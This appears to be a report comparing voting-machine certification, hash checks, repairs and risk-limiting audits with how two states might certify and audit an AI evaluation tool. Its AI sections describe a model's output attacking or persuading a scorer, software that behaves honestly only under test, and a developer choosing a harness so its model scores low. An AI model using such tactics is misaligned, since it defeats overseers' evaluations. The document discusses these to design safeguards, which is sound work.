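Bishop points out in an article on penetration testing that tests can show that flaws exist but never that none remain. The test specifications that Blaze and colleagues saw concentrated on whether the system gave the right result when it received correct data, but an attacker supplies incorrect data.

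But this explanation fits the flaws that California's teams missed better than the ones they found. Eight people found serious weaknesses in six weeks without reading most of the code, and Blaze called the work "surprisingly" easy. Testing could therefore have found those weaknesses.

The standards account for some of the failure. Sequoia defended its constant keys by saying that the federal standards allowed them. If it was right, even an excellent laboratory would have had no reason to fail the Edge for them. Bishop and Wagner argued more generally that manufacturers will build whatever regulators allow and the market demands.

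This helps explain Hall's later doubt that better people or a better process alone would have meant fewer problems. Researchers like him had believed that neither the laboratories nor NASED's technical committee had enough expertise. The review supports that belief when it comes to finding flaws, since different people looking at the same systems found a great many. But Hall's doubt was about problems in the field, and finding the flaws would not have been enough to prevent those. Blaze thought the systems needed a complete redesign. A laboratory that had found everything in the California reports would have had to fail all three systems, and counties under pressure to replace their old equipment would have had few better products to buy.

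So poor work by the laboratories probably explains why election officials did not know about the flaws, but not why the manufacturers built machines like these or why the standards allowed them.

Bowen withdrew approval of all three systems on 3 August and reapproved them with conditions. The reports also influenced later certification. The Brad Blog's *CA Computer Scientists Charge U.S. EAC Misused Security Findings from Landmark E-Voting* describes a letter in which members of the teams accused the EAC of approving a misuse of their findings in tests of a new Diebold system. Blaze and colleagues had warned in 2007 against treating their list of flaws as complete.

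### A similar review of A and B's tool

A and B would have at least as much reason as California did to want a hostile review of their evaluation tool. Several features of the 2007 review would be worth copying, though not its schedule.

The reviewers would need the source code and everything required to compile it, so that they could check that the program A runs is the one they had read. They would also need a working copy on the same kind of computers A uses, and all the documents before they started. They would not need A's secret model, because a small program could take its place and produce good answers, bad answers and attempts to cheat.

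Part of the red team should play the role of the model. Sequoia's and Hart's programmers trusted data from other parts of the system because they did not expect an attacker to have written it. An evaluation tool could have a similar weakness, because it takes in whatever the model produces. A file written by the model could in principle interfere with the scorer that opens it. If the scorer is a language model, the answer could include text designed to persuade it. The red team should also check whether the tool can distinguish a laboratory's test from a real evaluation, because software written by A could produce honest results only in the test.

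The number of weeks depends mostly on the length of the code. Suppose the tool has 40,000 lines and the states want one person from each side to read every line. At 100 lines an hour, the two readings would take 800 hours in total. Four people, each reading 20 hours a week, would finish in ten weeks. For a tool as long as Sequoia's system, they would need 200 weeks. Language models could speed up the first reading, but B would hardly want to rely on a model that A had built. The states would do better to keep the tool short. They would still have to decide what to do about the large programs it depends on, such as the software that isolates the test environment, because nobody on the team would have time to read them.

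A reasonable team might have four code readers, four attackers, two specialists in the tasks and their scoring, and two people to compare the documents with the code. Two or three of A's own operators could act as the blue team that Sequoia asked for, bringing the total to about 15 people, close to California's average of 14 for each system. The team would first attack the tool without any safeguards, then attack it as A would really run it, and report the two sets of results separately. California allowed about seven weeks for its review, but this one would take 16: two to set up, ten to read and attack, two for the defended test and two to write.

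To prevent the stalling that worried Schneier, the 16 weeks should begin only when the reviewers have everything, and A should not be able to use the tool until they finish. B might then delay A by claiming that something was missing, so the agreement would need to list every item in advance.

The states would also want to know how much to trust a team's report that it found nothing. They could ask a third party to hide 20 known faults in a copy of the tool before the review. If the team found 12, its success rate would be 60%, although with so few faults the true rate could be between about 36% and 81%. That estimate would apply only to faults like the planted ones. A's best programmers might hide a back door much more carefully, and B would have to assume that the reviewers could miss it.

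## Keeping the certified version in use, repairing it and withdrawing it

Laboratories and red teams examine one version of a voting system in one configuration. Counties then use the system for about ten years. During that time, manufacturers fix bugs, parts go out of production and technicians reinstall software. The certificate covers none of those changes until an authority approves them. Officials therefore have to both repair the machines and keep unapproved software off them, and the rules that keep it off often slow down repairs.

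### From the laboratory to the county

In August 2026 the EAC approved the laboratory's test report on VxSuite 4.0, a voting system from the non-profit manufacturer VotingWorks. The EAC's *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report* (2026) lists what VotingWorks still had to do before it could get a certificate. VotingWorks had to perform a "trusted build", which means compiling the approved source code into working programs under controlled conditions. It also had to deposit the software in an approved repository and give election officials a tool for identifying it. A VotingWorks manager and a laboratory official then had to sign a letter, under penalty of law, confirming that all this had been done.

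The trusted build solves a problem California's reviewers had in 2007, when they read Sequoia's source code but could not check that the programs in the machines came from it. The EAC now keeps a copy of the compiled software and its hash, so a county can hash the files on its own machines and compare the results. If they match, the county has the files from the trusted build, including any flaws the laboratory missed. The county can tell from a mismatch that something has changed, but not whether the change matters.

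States can ask the EAC's field services programme for help with these comparisons. The programme offers hash verification and reviews of systems in use, according to slides the EAC (2026) prepared for a meeting of state officials.

Small alterations go through a shorter process called an engineering change order, which avoids repeating months of testing. The EAC calls such changes "de minimis", meaning they don't materially alter what the system does or how reliably it does it. In June 2026, for example, the EAC approved a new power cord for one ES&S machine, which affected 17 certified versions of the company's system. It also let Hart replace a discontinued 8-gigabyte memory drive across 14 versions.

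Deciding which changes are minor is difficult. According to the EAC's summary of a change order, Unisyn, another manufacturer, replaced a 1-gigabyte USB drive with a larger one that also used a different file system, the format in which a drive stores data. The new file system may well be harmless, but it makes this more than a hardware change. Manufacturers also have a reason to describe changes as minor, because a change that the EAC decides is not minor becomes a modification that needs testing and certification, according to the EAC's *NOC 19.01 Software De Minimis Changes* (2019). Before that notice, the EAC had used the shorter process mainly for hardware, since a software change often required a new version and a new build.

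### An extra program on Diebold's server

In July 2007 Hoke and Kettyle compared the system Diebold had supplied for California's review with the configuration the state had approved, and found numerous differences. The election server had a program called JResult Client, which California had not certified and which had no record of testing. Many of the server's security settings were also disabled.

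A faulty or malicious program running alongside GEMS might have interfered with the count, though nothing suggests that JResult Client did. But GEMS 1.18.24 was approved on the assumption that it would run with a particular set of programs and settings, and this computer had a different set.

Diebold had sent the computer to people who were looking for faults in its products, so the company had a strong reason to configure it correctly. Hoke and Kettyle did not watch county staff use the system, and their audit can't show how many counties had the same extra program. But it does show that hashing only the files on the approved list isn't enough, because they can all match while an additional program is in another folder. The official also has to list everything else on the computer and check the settings.

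### The ExpressVote mismatch

In 2020 Texas examiners did check the hashes and found that one file was wrong, according to WhoWhatWhy's news article *Election Assistance Commission Investigated ES&S Voting Systems*. The EAC and ES&S declined to comment for the article, so it relies on Texas's side of the correspondence, which the Texas Secretary of State released and which includes emails from the EAC and a draft of an EAC letter.

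The machine was the ExpressVote, a touchscreen on which voters mark a ballot. In August 2020 the examiners asked to run the hash check themselves, and ES&S disclosed that its technicians had two ways of installing updates. A full installation produced the certified files, but a quicker one from a USB stick left a mismatch in one file, an image called sysload.bmp. ES&S considered the image harmless and counted this result as a match.

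ES&S argued that any other change to the image would also cause a mismatch, which would reveal an attack. Brian Mechler, one of the examiners, disagreed, because a county told to ignore the mismatch would have no reason to investigate it. He later added that an insider would now know which file nobody was checking.

ES&S also said that the test laboratory had known about the USB method. According to the draft EAC letter, both laboratories, SLI and Pro V&V, denied reviewing it. ES&S first told Texas that no machines in use had the problem, then acknowledged that some did.

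Texas reported the matter to the EAC on 23 September, about 40 days before the presidential election. The EAC's investigation soon extended to 17 more states and the District of Columbia. The EAC listed about 12,000 machines outside Texas that the problem might have affected, not counting 3,501 in Maryland that it considered probably unaffected. On 13 October the EAC told the states that it had approved the USB method as a de minimis change after the two laboratories analysed 19 versions of the software.

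SLI had a sensible way to close this gap. In its reports, it told counties to compare the odd file with a separate list of acceptable hashes and to do a full installation if the file matched none of them. But this instruction was at the end of the reports, and the EAC did not mention it in the email forwarding them to the states.

The EAC did not post the change order on its website until February 2021, around the time WhoWhatWhy asked for documents. The page first gave the approval date as 11 February 2021 and covered 35 versions. After the reporters asked about this, the EAC changed the date to October 2020 and the number of versions to 19. It didn't explain why it had removed the other 16, so some counties may have voted on machines whose update method nobody had approved.

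The examiners also found problems with the check itself. Mechler once forgot to load the file of certified hashes, and ES&S's checking program still reported that everything matched. ES&S's technicians were also running the check on software they had just installed, which defeats much of its purpose. Texas nevertheless certified the newer of the two systems it was examining in January 2021, on the examiners' recommendation. None of this is evidence that anyone tampered with an election. But the EAC took the problem seriously in the draft letter and the emails, and voters learned nothing about it until after the election.

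### Withdrawing approval in 2007

When a flaw is serious enough, an authority can withdraw its approval. On 3 August 2007, Debra Bowen withdrew approval of the Diebold, Hart and Sequoia systems that the university teams had broken into. She reapproved all three the same day with conditions, so no county lost its machines.

The conditions included stricter security requirements. The California Secretary of State also lists special regulations, now expired, for counting votes by hand after an election. Bowen revised the conditions for Diebold and Sequoia in October 2007, for Hart that December, and for Sequoia again in October 2009.

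On 3 August Bowen withdrew approval of a fourth system, ES&S's InkaVote Plus, without immediately restoring it. The university teams had not examined that system over the summer. Reviewers then read its source code, tested the system by attacking it, and reported on 2 October. After a public hearing in November and a report on accessibility, Bowen approved it with conditions on 2 January 2008, about a month before the presidential primary. Within five months, California had reapproved every system whose approval it had withdrawn.

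Bowen had little choice, because most of California's counties used one of the first three systems and a county can't replace its voting equipment in six months. When Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, switched from Dominion's equipment to Hart's in 2026, it had to choose a supplier, sign a lease and wait for the state to approve the new model. Six full-time employees then had to test 372 devices before the November election, which they expected to take two weeks, according to the Times Leader's *Luzerne County starts required voting equipment testing*. The county still had to train its poll workers.

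A county that had planned to use machines could in principle count by hand, but it would have to find and train a great many people, because American ballots often combine federal, state and local races with several ballot measures. Withdrawing a system shortly before an election may therefore cause more trouble than leaving the flaw in place.

Manufacturers know this, so they have less reason to fear withdrawal as an election approaches. Conditions are easier to impose, but counties do most of the extra work, even though the manufacturer sold them the flawed system. North Carolina has a better approach, which is to require manufacturers to post a bond or letter of credit for damage caused by defects. According to the EAC's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026), this can include the cost of holding a new election. The state can then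 make a manufacturer pay without taking machines away from voters. A bond would be less useful against a flaw that nobody has exploited, because the damage would be hard to prove.

### Why known flaws stay in use

A repair can be very small. Wagner's group thought in 2006 that a few lines of code would fix each flaw in Diebold's interpreter. But a repaired program has a new hash, which makes it a different version, and the old certificate doesn't cover it. VotingWorks publishes its source code, so anybody can find a flaw and suggest a correction. Even so, any change to the code must go back to the EAC before customers can use it, according to Levine (2025), in *Can publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?*

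This rule makes sense because a patch can break something that used to work, and a dishonest programmer could use one to add malicious code after the review. But when an approved version has a known flaw, a county must choose between that version and a repaired one that hasn't been approved, and the law in many states allows only the approved version.

How long this lasts depends on the route. Hart applied for approval of Verity Vanguard 1.1, a modified version of its newest system, on 7 August 2025, according to the EAC's *Verity Vanguard 1.1* (2026). The EAC certified it on 26 June 2026, almost eleven months later. In the ExpressVote case, the EAC approved the change 20 days after hearing about the problem. The EAC can evidently act fast when an election is close and it is willing to call the change minor. Vanguard 1.1 was not an emergency, so the two cases don't show how long an urgent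 repair to the vote-counting code would take.

Georgia had to decide what to do about flaws in its statewide voting system. Since 2020 its in-person voters have used Dominion touchscreen machines that print a marked ballot. J. Alex Halderman, who had earlier read Diebold's code for California, examined one of these machines as an expert witness in a lawsuit against the state. He found ways to install malicious software that could change votes. In June 2022 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory describing nine vulnerabilities in the machine. CISA said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election.

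Georgia was using version 5.5-A of Dominion's system, which the EAC had certified in January 2019. On 16 March 2023, the EAC certified version 5.17, which included Dominion's repairs, but Georgia decided not to install it until after the 2024 presidential election. Georgians therefore voted in that election on machines with flaws that CISA had described 29 months earlier, although the version with repairs had been federally certified for 20 months.

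The state argued that staff would have to update and retest tens of thousands of machines, and that rushing could cause new errors. That is a strong reason not to start in the summer of 2024, but a much weaker one for not starting in the spring of 2023, a year and a half before the election. Waiting also left the machines at greater risk than before Halderman's work, because attackers could read the advisory too.

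The testing rules caused only part of the delay in Georgia. The federal certificate came about nine months after the advisory, and the state's own decision added more than twice that time.

### The slow arrival of VVSG 2.0

Replacing the standard takes longer than replacing a version. By the autumn of 2026 the EAC had certified four systems under VVSG 2.0.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2021 | The EAC adopts VVSG 2.0 |
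| Late 2022 | The EAC accredits both laboratories to test against it |
| February 2023 | The first manufacturer submits an application |
| 7 July 2025 | The EAC certifies Hart's Verity Vanguard 1.0 |
| 26 November 2025 | The EAC certifies Smartmatic's VSR1 2.1 |
| 26 June 2026 | The EAC certifies Hart's Verity Vanguard 1.1 |
| September 2026 | VotingWorks announces the certification of VxSuite 4.0 |

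The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) counts four, but two are versions of the same Hart system, so only three manufacturers have succeeded. ES&S and Liberty Vote, which bought Dominion, are still waiting. VotingWorks and Hart have already submitted their next versions, according to the EAC's list of systems under test.

Almost two years passed before a laboratory could test against the new guidelines, and no manufacturer could have shortened that wait. SLI told the EAC that a system may have to meet about 1,200 requirements and that a new campaign can involve 6,000 to 8,000 individual tests. Manufacturers typically pay around $1 million for this testing. Yet the laboratory's staff reportedly spent a little over 6,000 hours on Vanguard 1.0, about what three people work in a year, so much of the delay must have come from other work, such as building the new systems, correcting faults and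 asking the EAC what a requirement meant.

VxSuite 4.0 took a year and a half to get through testing. SLI issued the first test plan on 14 February 2025, according to the revision history in *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 EAC Certification Test Plan As Run* (Bickley, 2026), and the EAC approved the final report on 27 August 2026. The EAC expects later systems to move faster because it has settled many questions of interpretation.

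States then do their own reviews. Hart InterCivic announced that Texas was the sixth state to approve Vanguard. Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, wanted to use Vanguard in its May 2026 primary but had to borrow an older Hart system because the state had not finished its review.

Counties can still buy systems certified under the 2005 guidelines. The EAC stopped taking applications for new systems under those guidelines on 15 November 2023, but it still allows what it calls limited maintenance modifications, including security patches and bug fixes. Under this policy it certified ClearVote 2.5, a new version of an older system, in November 2025, four months after it certified Vanguard. The policy makes old machines safer and also easier to keep. The EAC tells election officials that all its certified systems are secure, whichever guidelines they passed. But it is hard to see why the commission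 needed to rewrite the 2005 guidelines so thoroughly if passing them was enough to show that a system is secure.

Old certificates usually stay in effect. A 2025 executive order directed the EAC to rescind certificates issued under earlier standards, but the EAC has not done so. Under a January 2026 policy, the EAC removes a version from its active list when no jurisdiction uses it and its manufacturer has stopped supporting it, so the removal doesn't force anyone to change machines.

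When most counties replace their equipment therefore depends on money and habit. On average, they have replaced it after 9.7 years. The EAC estimates that replacing every voting machine in the country with a VVSG 2.0 system in 2028 would cost roughly $2.71 billion. It expects counties to replace more than half of their equipment between 2026 and 2032, though not always with systems certified to the new guidelines. A requirement the EAC wrote in 2021 may still not apply to a large share of American votes ten years later.

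### One AI model with two scores

Configuration can matter more for an AI evaluation tool than for a voting machine. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another of the foundation's harnesses, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory.

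Both scores came from the same model on the same benchmark, and neither was a mistake. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair basis for comparing models, because every company's model gets the same harness. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do when someone sets it up well.

A gap of 37 percentage points could easily put the same model above or below A and B's 40% limit. A certificate for the evaluation tool would therefore have to specify the harness and its settings as exactly as California specified GEMS 1.18.24. If it specified only the tasks and the scorer, A could choose a harness that made its model look weak.

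Keeping the same harness creates another problem, because one that suits today's models may suit next year's badly. A's newer model could score 30% under the certified harness and 60% under the one A uses for its own customers. The second figure is the important one for an agreement about deployment. A and B could require two evaluations, one with the certified harness and one with the harness A intends to deploy, and apply the limit to the higher score. B's engineers would also want the right to try their own harness, since A would gain nothing by building a good one for the test.

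A hash would not detect some changes. If the scorer is a language model that the tool reaches over the internet, the company that runs the model could update it while every file of the evaluation tool still matched. The two states would need to keep their own copy of the scoring model and include it in the trusted build. They would also need a version of Hoke and Kettyle's audit for the system that A eventually deploys, to look for tools or training that the tested model did not have.

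### Repairs and expiry under the agreement

AI companies release new models much faster than election authorities approve voting systems. METR published its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Hart's modest upgrade took nearly eleven months to certify, and more than four years passed before the first system was approved under VVSG 2.0. If every new model needed a newly certified tool, A and B would always be arguing about models that A had already replaced.

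The states don't need a separate certificate for every model, because the certificate covers the tool. The same tool can test many models as long as its harness still works properly with them. The states would need a quick way to repair the tool and a date on which they must review it. The rules and numbers below are proposals.

Suppose an operator discovers that the scorer crashes on very long answers and records them as failures. The correction is three lines of code. An emergency repair could work like this:

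1. The developer sends both states' laboratories the old code, the new code and an explanation of the fault.
2. The laboratories compile the repaired version together and record its hash.
3. They run the old and new scorers on 5,000 saved attempts and compare the results.
4. They check every attempt whose score has changed against the explanation.

If the explanation is correct, only very long answers should get a different score. If 60 scores change and only 58 of them belong to very long answers, the laboratories should hold the repair back until they can explain the other two. This comparison could be finished in days, because the reviewers read only the changed lines and a small number of attempts. It would not catch a back door designed to stay inactive on the saved attempts, so the approval should be provisional. A 60-day period would give the laboratories time for a closer review.

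While the repair is under way, A should not use the tool to clear new models. Otherwise A would have a reason to keep a fault that helps it, and could postpone the repair, as Georgia did with its update. But B might take advantage of this rule by reporting one trivial fault after another to keep A waiting. The third laboratory, which already settles disputes about faults, could decide within a week whether a fault is serious enough to stop the tool. Limiting any pause to 30 days would protect A further, but if nobody could fix a fault in that time, the states would have to choose between using a faulty tool and having no tool.

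The laboratories should then run the repaired scorer on old results. If the crash had hidden 45 of A's successes, its model's true score would be 345 and nothing would change. If it had hidden 110, the score would be 410, and A would be using a model that the agreement forbids. The states would have to decide beforehand how soon A must withdraw it. Withdrawal would be expensive for A, which might have done nothing wrong, but letting A keep the model would reward it for faults that lower its scores.

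Twelve months seems a reasonable term for a certificate. A shorter term would leave little time between reviews, and with a longer one the harness could fall well behind the models. As with voting certificates, an expiry date has little effect if no replacement is ready, because the authority then has to extend the old approval. Work on the successor should start when six months remain, which leaves time for a 16-week hostile review. After the review, the laboratories could run the old and new tools on the same models for a month, so that both states can see how much of any change in a score comes from the tool.

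Either state should also be able to demand an early review if it shows that another harness raises an existing model's score by, say, 5 percentage points. Astra's two scores differed by more than 35 points.

If the successor is late, the states could extend the old certificate once, by three months. After that, A would have to stop deploying new models, which gives B a reason to delay the successor. B's laboratory should therefore not be able to block it alone. The third laboratory would decide whether an objection justified further delay.

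## Checking a result without trusting the software

Testing, hostile review and careful updates are meant to make a program trustworthy. Election officials can also check the result itself against evidence that the program could not have altered. A missed flaw in the code then matters much less.

### Rivest and Wack's definition

Ronald Rivest, a computer scientist at MIT, and John Wack, who worked at NIST, named this idea "software independence" in July 2006, the same month Freeman inspected CIBER's laboratory. They wrote *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006) for the committee drafting the next federal guidelines, and software independence eventually became a requirement in VVSG 2.0.

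Ronald Rivest and John Wack call a voting system software-independent if "an undetected change or error in its software" cannot lead to "an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". An undetected error is one that nobody has found yet, and any large program probably has some. An undetectable change in the outcome is a wrong result that leaves no evidence. So a software-independent system can have many faults, as long as any fault that produces the wrong winner also leaves evidence that somebody could find.

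Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, suggested applying the definition by imagining an attacker who can secretly replace all the software in a voting system. If the attacker could then change the winner without fear of discovery, the system depends on its software.

A strongly software-independent system lets officials correct a wrong outcome without rerunning the election, while a weakly software-independent one only lets them discover that the outcome is wrong. The difference can come from the law rather than the machine. Suppose a touchscreen prints a paper record for each voter to check. If officials may use the paper as the official ballot, they can count it and declare the right winner, but if they may use it only to look for errors, they would have to rerun the election to correct a wrong outcome.

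Rivest's maxim for this approach is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Without it, someone must show that the code has no serious fault, that every machine runs that code and that nobody has tampered with it. California's reviewers did not have time to read most of Sequoia's code, let alone prove it correct. Rivest accepts that a voting program may well be correct, but thinks it is effectively impossible to convince other people that it is. With a software-independent system, officials only need enough evidence to tell whether the reported winner won, which is a far smaller job.

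Rivest and Wack thought it would be reasonable to ban software-dependent systems altogether. They thought authorities that did certify one should at least demand a formal proof that its program was correct.

A county loses the benefit of software independence if it never checks the paper ballots. A scanner that stores ballots in a locked box meets the definition even if nobody ever opens the box. A laboratory can establish that an audit is possible, but election officials have to carry it out.

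### Touchscreens, pens and printers

A paperless touchscreen fails the test because its only record of a vote is the one its own software wrote, so there is nothing to compare it with. Some errors are still obvious. Rivest and Wack mention a voting system that could hold only 3,000 votes, though officials expected it to hold 10,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and part of the election had to be rerun. A program that moved votes from Smith to Jones would be much harder to notice, because the total number of votes would still be right.

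A hand-marked paper ballot lets people check a result without trusting the software. Appel and Stark (2020) point out that the marks necessarily reflect what the voter did. Voters can still overlook a race or misunderstand the instructions, but software can't change a pen mark. If the scanner misreads the ballot, people can read it themselves.

A ballot printed by a machine is a harder case. Rivest classes such systems as software-independent, but he assumes that enough voters look at the printout to notice when it is wrong. Halderman (2017) told a Senate committee that voters often fail to notice when the paper records that some touchscreens print don't match their choices.

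Suppose a machine prints the wrong candidate's name on 200 of 10,000 ballots, and 5% of those 200 voters notice. Ten people complain and get new ballots, and the other 190 wrong ballots go into the box. A later hand count would count all 190 for the wrong candidate, because the paper itself is wrong. Officials might suspect the machine, or they might decide that the ten people had pressed the wrong button. Even if they were sure the machine was at fault, they could not work out what the 190 voters had wanted, so in practice this system may be only weakly software-independent.

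Rivest and Wack acknowledge that a blind voter who needs software to read the printout aloud depends on that software to check the ballot.

Some cryptographic voting systems provide evidence other than paper by letting a voter test whether the machine has recorded a vote correctly. Each test has at least an even chance of catching a false record. If a machine altered ten votes and voters tested every one, the chance that all ten would go undetected is at most 1 in 1,024.

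### How a risk-limiting audit works

Officials could check any paper-based result by counting every ballot by hand, but most of that work is unnecessary when the machines were right. In 2008, Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a check that takes less work. In a risk-limiting audit, people read randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would produce the same winner. If they don't find that evidence, they count every ballot.

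The guarantee, as Stark (2022), in *ALPHA*, states it, is that if the reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at most a known chance of failing to correct it before it becomes final. That chance is the risk limit. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, describe the procedure, which in outline goes like this:

1. Officials check that they have kept the paper ballots complete and unaltered since election day.
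2. They prepare a manifest, which is a list of where the ballots are. For example, it might list 230 ballots in batch 1, 312 in batch 2 and 280 in batch 3.
3. They set the risk limit and the rules for interpreting unclear marks.
4. People with different interests each contribute to a random number, for example by rolling dice. A published program uses this number, called the seed, to choose the ballots. If it chooses ballot 254, the auditors fetch the 24th ballot in batch 2.
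5. The auditors read the chosen ballots and calculate whether the evidence is strong enough.
6. If it is, they stop. Otherwise they draw more ballots, and may end up counting them all. The result of a full count replaces the machines' result.

Outsiders can check each of these choices. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) calls for officials to publish the seed and the algorithms and to let observers see every ballot in the audit.

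A risk limit of 5% means that if the machines named the wrong winner, the audit has at most a 5% chance of missing the error. People often misread it as a 5% chance that the final result is wrong. The audit will not overturn a correct result, because only a full hand count can change the outcome.

When Merced County, California, audited its November 2011 election, its voting system couldn't report how it had read each ballot, so a doctoral student wrote software that read scanned images of all 7,120 ballots. In the race for mayor of the city of Merced, the leading candidate had 2,231 votes and the runner-up had 2,037. Four people each supplied two digits of the seed used to select ballots at random. The auditors then compared 198 ballots with the student's records, found no differences, and stopped. The student's program was uncertified, but it didn't need certification for this purpose because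 the auditors checked its records against the ballots.

### About 600 ballots, or about 62

The amount of work depends mainly on the margin and on whether the auditors have the machine's record of each ballot. Suppose Smith beat Jones by 10 percentage points, 55% to 45%, and officials choose a risk limit of 5%.

In a ballot-polling audit, people read only the paper ballots. According to Stark, the simplest and most widely tried method is BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates introduced in *BRAVO*. The auditors start with the number 1. They multiply it by 1.1 (twice Smith's reported share) for every Smith vote they draw, and by 0.9 (twice Jones's share) for every Jones vote. They stop if the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit.

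If the race was really a tie, the two kinds of vote are equally likely, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 and the number has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits its chance of ever reaching 20 to at most 1 in 20, which is the source of the 5% guarantee. If Jones actually won, the chance is smaller still.

If Smith really did get 55%, the number tends to grow, but slowly. *ClipAudit* (Rivest, 2017) gives the expected sample as 2 ln(1/α)/*m*², where α is the risk limit and *m* is the margin. Here that is 2 × 2.996/0.01, or 599 ballots. The formula slightly underestimates the sample. In a 60–40 race with a 10% risk limit, it gives 115 ballots, while simulations averaged 119. The sample size also varies by chance, and about one audit in ten at Smith's margin would need at least twice the average.

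A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots, because the auditors check each one against the machine's record of it. A single error can change the margin by at most two votes, by recording a Jones vote as a Smith vote. If 100,000 people voted and Smith's reported margin was 10,000, at least 5,000 records (5%) must be wrong for Smith not to have won. The chance that *n* randomly drawn ballots include none of these errors is at most 0.95^*n*, which falls below 5% at 59 ballots.

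Auditors use a slightly more cautious formula so that one bad error in the sample doesn't force a full count. UC Berkeley's *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* uses an adjustment factor of γ = 1.03905, which makes the required sample with no errors ln α/ln(1 − *m*/2γ), or 61 ballots. The simpler approximation 2γ ln(1/α)/*m* gives about 62. It matches Lindeman and Stark's rule of 4.8/*m* at a 10% risk limit, and at 5% it gives 6.2/*m*.

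If discrepancies appear, the sample has to grow. At this margin, each ballot that wrongly increased Smith's lead by one vote adds 14 ballots to the sample, and each that increased it by two adds 70.

| Margin | Ballots if people only read them | Ballots if people compare them with machine records, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 62 |
| 5% | 2,400 | 125 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 620 |
| 0.1% | 6,000,000 | 6,200 |

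When the margin is a tenth as large, a polling audit needs a hundred times as many ballots, but a comparison audit needs only ten times as many. The size of the electorate hardly matters unless the sample approaches a full count. In the 2008 presidential election, Californians cast 13.7 million ballots, and Barack Obama got a reported 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculated that auditors could have confirmed his win in the state at a 10% risk limit by reading about 97 ballots.

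Comparison is the obvious choice only when auditors can find the ballot that matches each record. Polling-place scanners drop ballots into a bin in no particular order to protect voters' privacy. Even if the scanner prints a number on each ballot, someone may have to look through half a batch to find the right one. Auditors can instead count whole batches by hand and compare the totals, but a simulation cited in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) found that this would mean reading over 500,000 ballots at a 1% margin in Connecticut.

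A proposed method starts from the paper ballot instead of the machine's record. Auditors draw a ballot at random, read its printed number and look up the matching record. An attacker could defeat this by printing the same number on several ballots, which would leave false records that match no paper, so the method also tests for repeated numbers. At a 1% margin in Connecticut, it would need 55% fewer ballots than the best polling methods.

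### When the paper cannot settle it

An audit checks whether the machine count matches the paper ballots. If somebody replaced a box of ballots before the audit, the auditors would confirm the fraudulent result. Lindeman and Stark therefore want evidence that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots before the audit begins, and they warn that the audit "might be mere theater" without it.

Missing ballots, which can happen when a touchscreen machine's printer jams or runs out of paper, cause a similar problem. If 300 ballots are missing and the margin is 200 votes, reading the remaining ballots can't prove who won. If the margin is 20,000, officials can assume that all 300 were for the loser and still confirm the result.

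Officials also need an independent count of the ballots. Fuller and colleagues warn that errors in the manifest about as large as the margin can invalidate the guarantee. Counting every batch by hand avoids this, but in their model it takes up 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. Electronic pollbooks, which poll workers use to check voters in, can also weaken the count. Rivest argues that if a pollbook keeps no paper record of each voter, officials have to rely on its software for the number of ballots there should be.

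Sampling saves little work in very close elections. At a margin of 0.1%, a ballot-polling audit would need to examine about six million ballots on average, more than are cast in many states. A full hand count would be the sensible choice, though if the margin is only a few votes, disputes about unclear marks could decide the winner.

### How common are these audits?

In 2012 no state required risk-limiting audits. Colorado began using them in 2017. By then at least 29 states required some kind of post-election audit, but Halderman told the Senate that most of their procedures were not designed to catch an attack. Some states let officials check the ballots by running them through the same machines again.

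Georgia's 2022 audit counted more than 231,000 ballot cards, according to Stark (2023), who calculated that a newer method would have needed about 1,300. Fuller and colleagues write that places whose scanners print numbers on ballots often use batch or polling audits, because finding individual ballots is too much trouble. Most states probably still don't require a risk-limiting audit, though sampling is rarely the obstacle. In *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) found that, if the reported margins in the 2016 presidential election were right, a 1% sample would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the winner in 42 states at a 5% risk limit.

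Halderman estimated in 2017 that auditing federal elections nationally would cost less than $20 million a year. That is under 1% of the EAC's recent estimate for replacing every voting machine.

### What would serve as the paper ballot for A and B?

The closest equivalent in an AI evaluation is the transcript of each run, together with the files the model produced. If A's tool saved both for all 1,000 runs, B could score some of the runs itself and compare its verdicts with the tool's.

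With these records, the states could find and correct scoring errors without running the model again, so the evaluation would be strongly software-independent with respect to the scorer. A fault in the harness is harder to repair. If the harness stopped attempts after ten minutes when the agreement allowed an hour, the times in the transcripts might reveal the fault. But the transcripts wouldn't show what the model would have done in the other 50 minutes, so the states would have to repeat those runs. For this kind of fault, the evaluation is at best weakly software-independent.

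B would also want to prevent A from altering the records. A could give B a hash of every transcript and its files before anyone chose the sample. Each state could then contribute to the random seed, as the people in Merced did, so that neither could choose or predict which runs B would examine.

### Rescoring 29 runs

If A's model really reached the limit of 400 successes but the tool recorded only 300, at least 100 of the 1,000 verdicts must be wrong. A run that B draws at random then has at most a 90% chance of having a correct verdict. The chance that 29 randomly drawn runs all have correct verdicts is about 0.9^29, or 4.7%. So if the true score was 40% or more, rescoring 29 runs gives B about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong verdict.

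This is a comparison audit with a 5% risk limit. It needs about half as many items as the audit of the election with a 10-point margin, because a wrong verdict changes the score by only one success, while a misread ballot can change the margin by two votes. Twice as many verdicts must be wrong for the reported result to be wrong, so the errors are easier to find.

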